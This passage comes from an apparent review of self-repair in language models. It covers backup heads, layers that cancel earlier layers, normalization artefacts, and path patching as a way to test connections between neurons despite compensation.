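Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name task in GPT-2 Small. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could affect followed the rule, all with negative slopes, which fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that copying heads inhibit the backups. There is weaker evidence that the rule covers self-repair in general. The main experiment used one task and only units whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so the high proportion of negative slopes may not be typical. The line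 also levels off once the signal goes well beyond its normal range.

Layers often counteract earlier ones even when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Doubling the earlier layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing that output often led the next layer to write something similar to what was missing, especially early in the model. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern between adjacent layers but still repairs itself, so the pattern can't fully explain self-repair.

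### Learned function or by-product

Components don't disappear when a model runs normally, so it isn't obvious why training would produce a repair mechanism. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might occasionally break a component, which would favor models that can work without it.

Rushing and Nanda favour a different possibility, that each layer reduces whatever error remains in the current prediction. When an earlier head has already copied the name, a later head has less error to reduce, but removing the earlier head leaves that error for the later one. Backup heads do start copying names when they are given the same residual stream that the main copying heads read. But some kinds of heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have backups.

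LayerNorm's rescaling is surely a by-product of its division step. Other apparent repair could be an artefact of activations that never occur on real text, and setting a head's output to zero makes this risk especially high. In Pythia-160M, zeroing one last-layer head could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token. No attention or MLP layer came after the head, so only the rescaling could have caused the rise.

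However, artefacts can't explain most of the recent findings. In Ahmad and colleagues' audit, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response. Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30% may be higher because they used a different intervention. Swapping a neuron's activation for its value on the opposite statement, unlike removing a head, doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream. When Gong and colleagues froze the normalization divisors, the backup heads still kept about 80% of the increase in their effect.

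The response also depends on what an experimenter removes. Gong and colleagues chose 16 other sets of three heads that matched the main copying heads in depth and in the damage their removal caused. Removing these sets revealed the backups no better than chance (a score of 0.40). *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that, in a vision model, compensation also depended on what the removed block computed rather than on the size of the disturbance.

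Most likely, training produces the opposing connections because they help on ordinary text, and repair is a side effect. Copy suppression fits this explanation because it lowers the model's loss when no component has been removed. The corrections Patrawala and colleagues describe also seem to be learned, since in one model, OLMo 7B, they were absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%. Their purpose is still unclear. One hypothesis is that a layer produces several possible interpretations of a token and the next layer removes the wrong ones, but the researchers haven't tested it.

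### Testing a connection in spite of self-repair

The most useful change when testing whether one neuron drives another is to record the downstream neuron's activation as well as the output. If neuron A strongly activates neuron C, removing A lowers C's activation even when a third unit restores the output.

Measuring C doesn't always show A's direct effect, because a neuron B between A and C can offset it, as in the earlier example of direct and total effects. Holding B at its original activation isolates the direct effect.

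Path patching, the method behind the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 Small, does this for every other route at once. For two neurons, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original text and record all activations.
2. Run it on a second text and record A's activation there.
3. Run the original text again with A at its value from the second text, but hold everything between A and C at its recorded value, including attention patterns and LayerNorm divisors.
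4. Record C's activation. To see what this connection does to the output, pass C's new activation on and let later layers respond.

McDougall and colleagues applied the same principle to the copy-suppressing head they studied. They ablated its direct path to the output separately from its paths through later components, and found that most of the head's effect on the loss came from the direct path.

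Holding units fixed can also show which ones carry out a repair. After removing the three main copying heads, Gong and colleagues fixed the outputs of the eight backups at their values in the intact model, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. This drop is strong evidence that the backups had been supporting the answer, but it is only about half of the 1.11 by which their contribution had risen, perhaps because other components then compensated for them.

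The replacement activation should come from a real text, preferably one that differs from the original in a single relevant detail. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* explains why the two texts should be similar. Researchers can put a head's activation from the second text into a run on the original, or do the reverse. The two results differ if the head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing, and the difference tends to grow with the distance between the activations. This dependence also makes backup heads look unimportant in the intact model.

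In GPT-2 Small, the two procedures ranked heads almost identically (correlation 0.996) when the texts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. In the name task, the correlation was 0.92 when the second text swapped the two names, but 0.51 when it differed more. So although replacing a head's output with its output on a random passage, as Rushing and Nanda did, avoids impossible values for that head, it can still create a combination of activations that no text would produce.

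These precautions would also improve the experiment suggested earlier for the neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that can switch the answer between "Austin" and "Texas". Researchers could set an upstream neuron to the value it takes on the same question about Oakland, instead of setting it to zero. They could then record the downstream neuron's activation in two runs, first with the layers in between held fixed and then with those layers free to respond. A large change in the first run and a small one in the second would mean that the connection is real but something between the two neurons offsets it. If the change were small in both runs, the connection would matter little for this pair of questions, whatever its attribution score.
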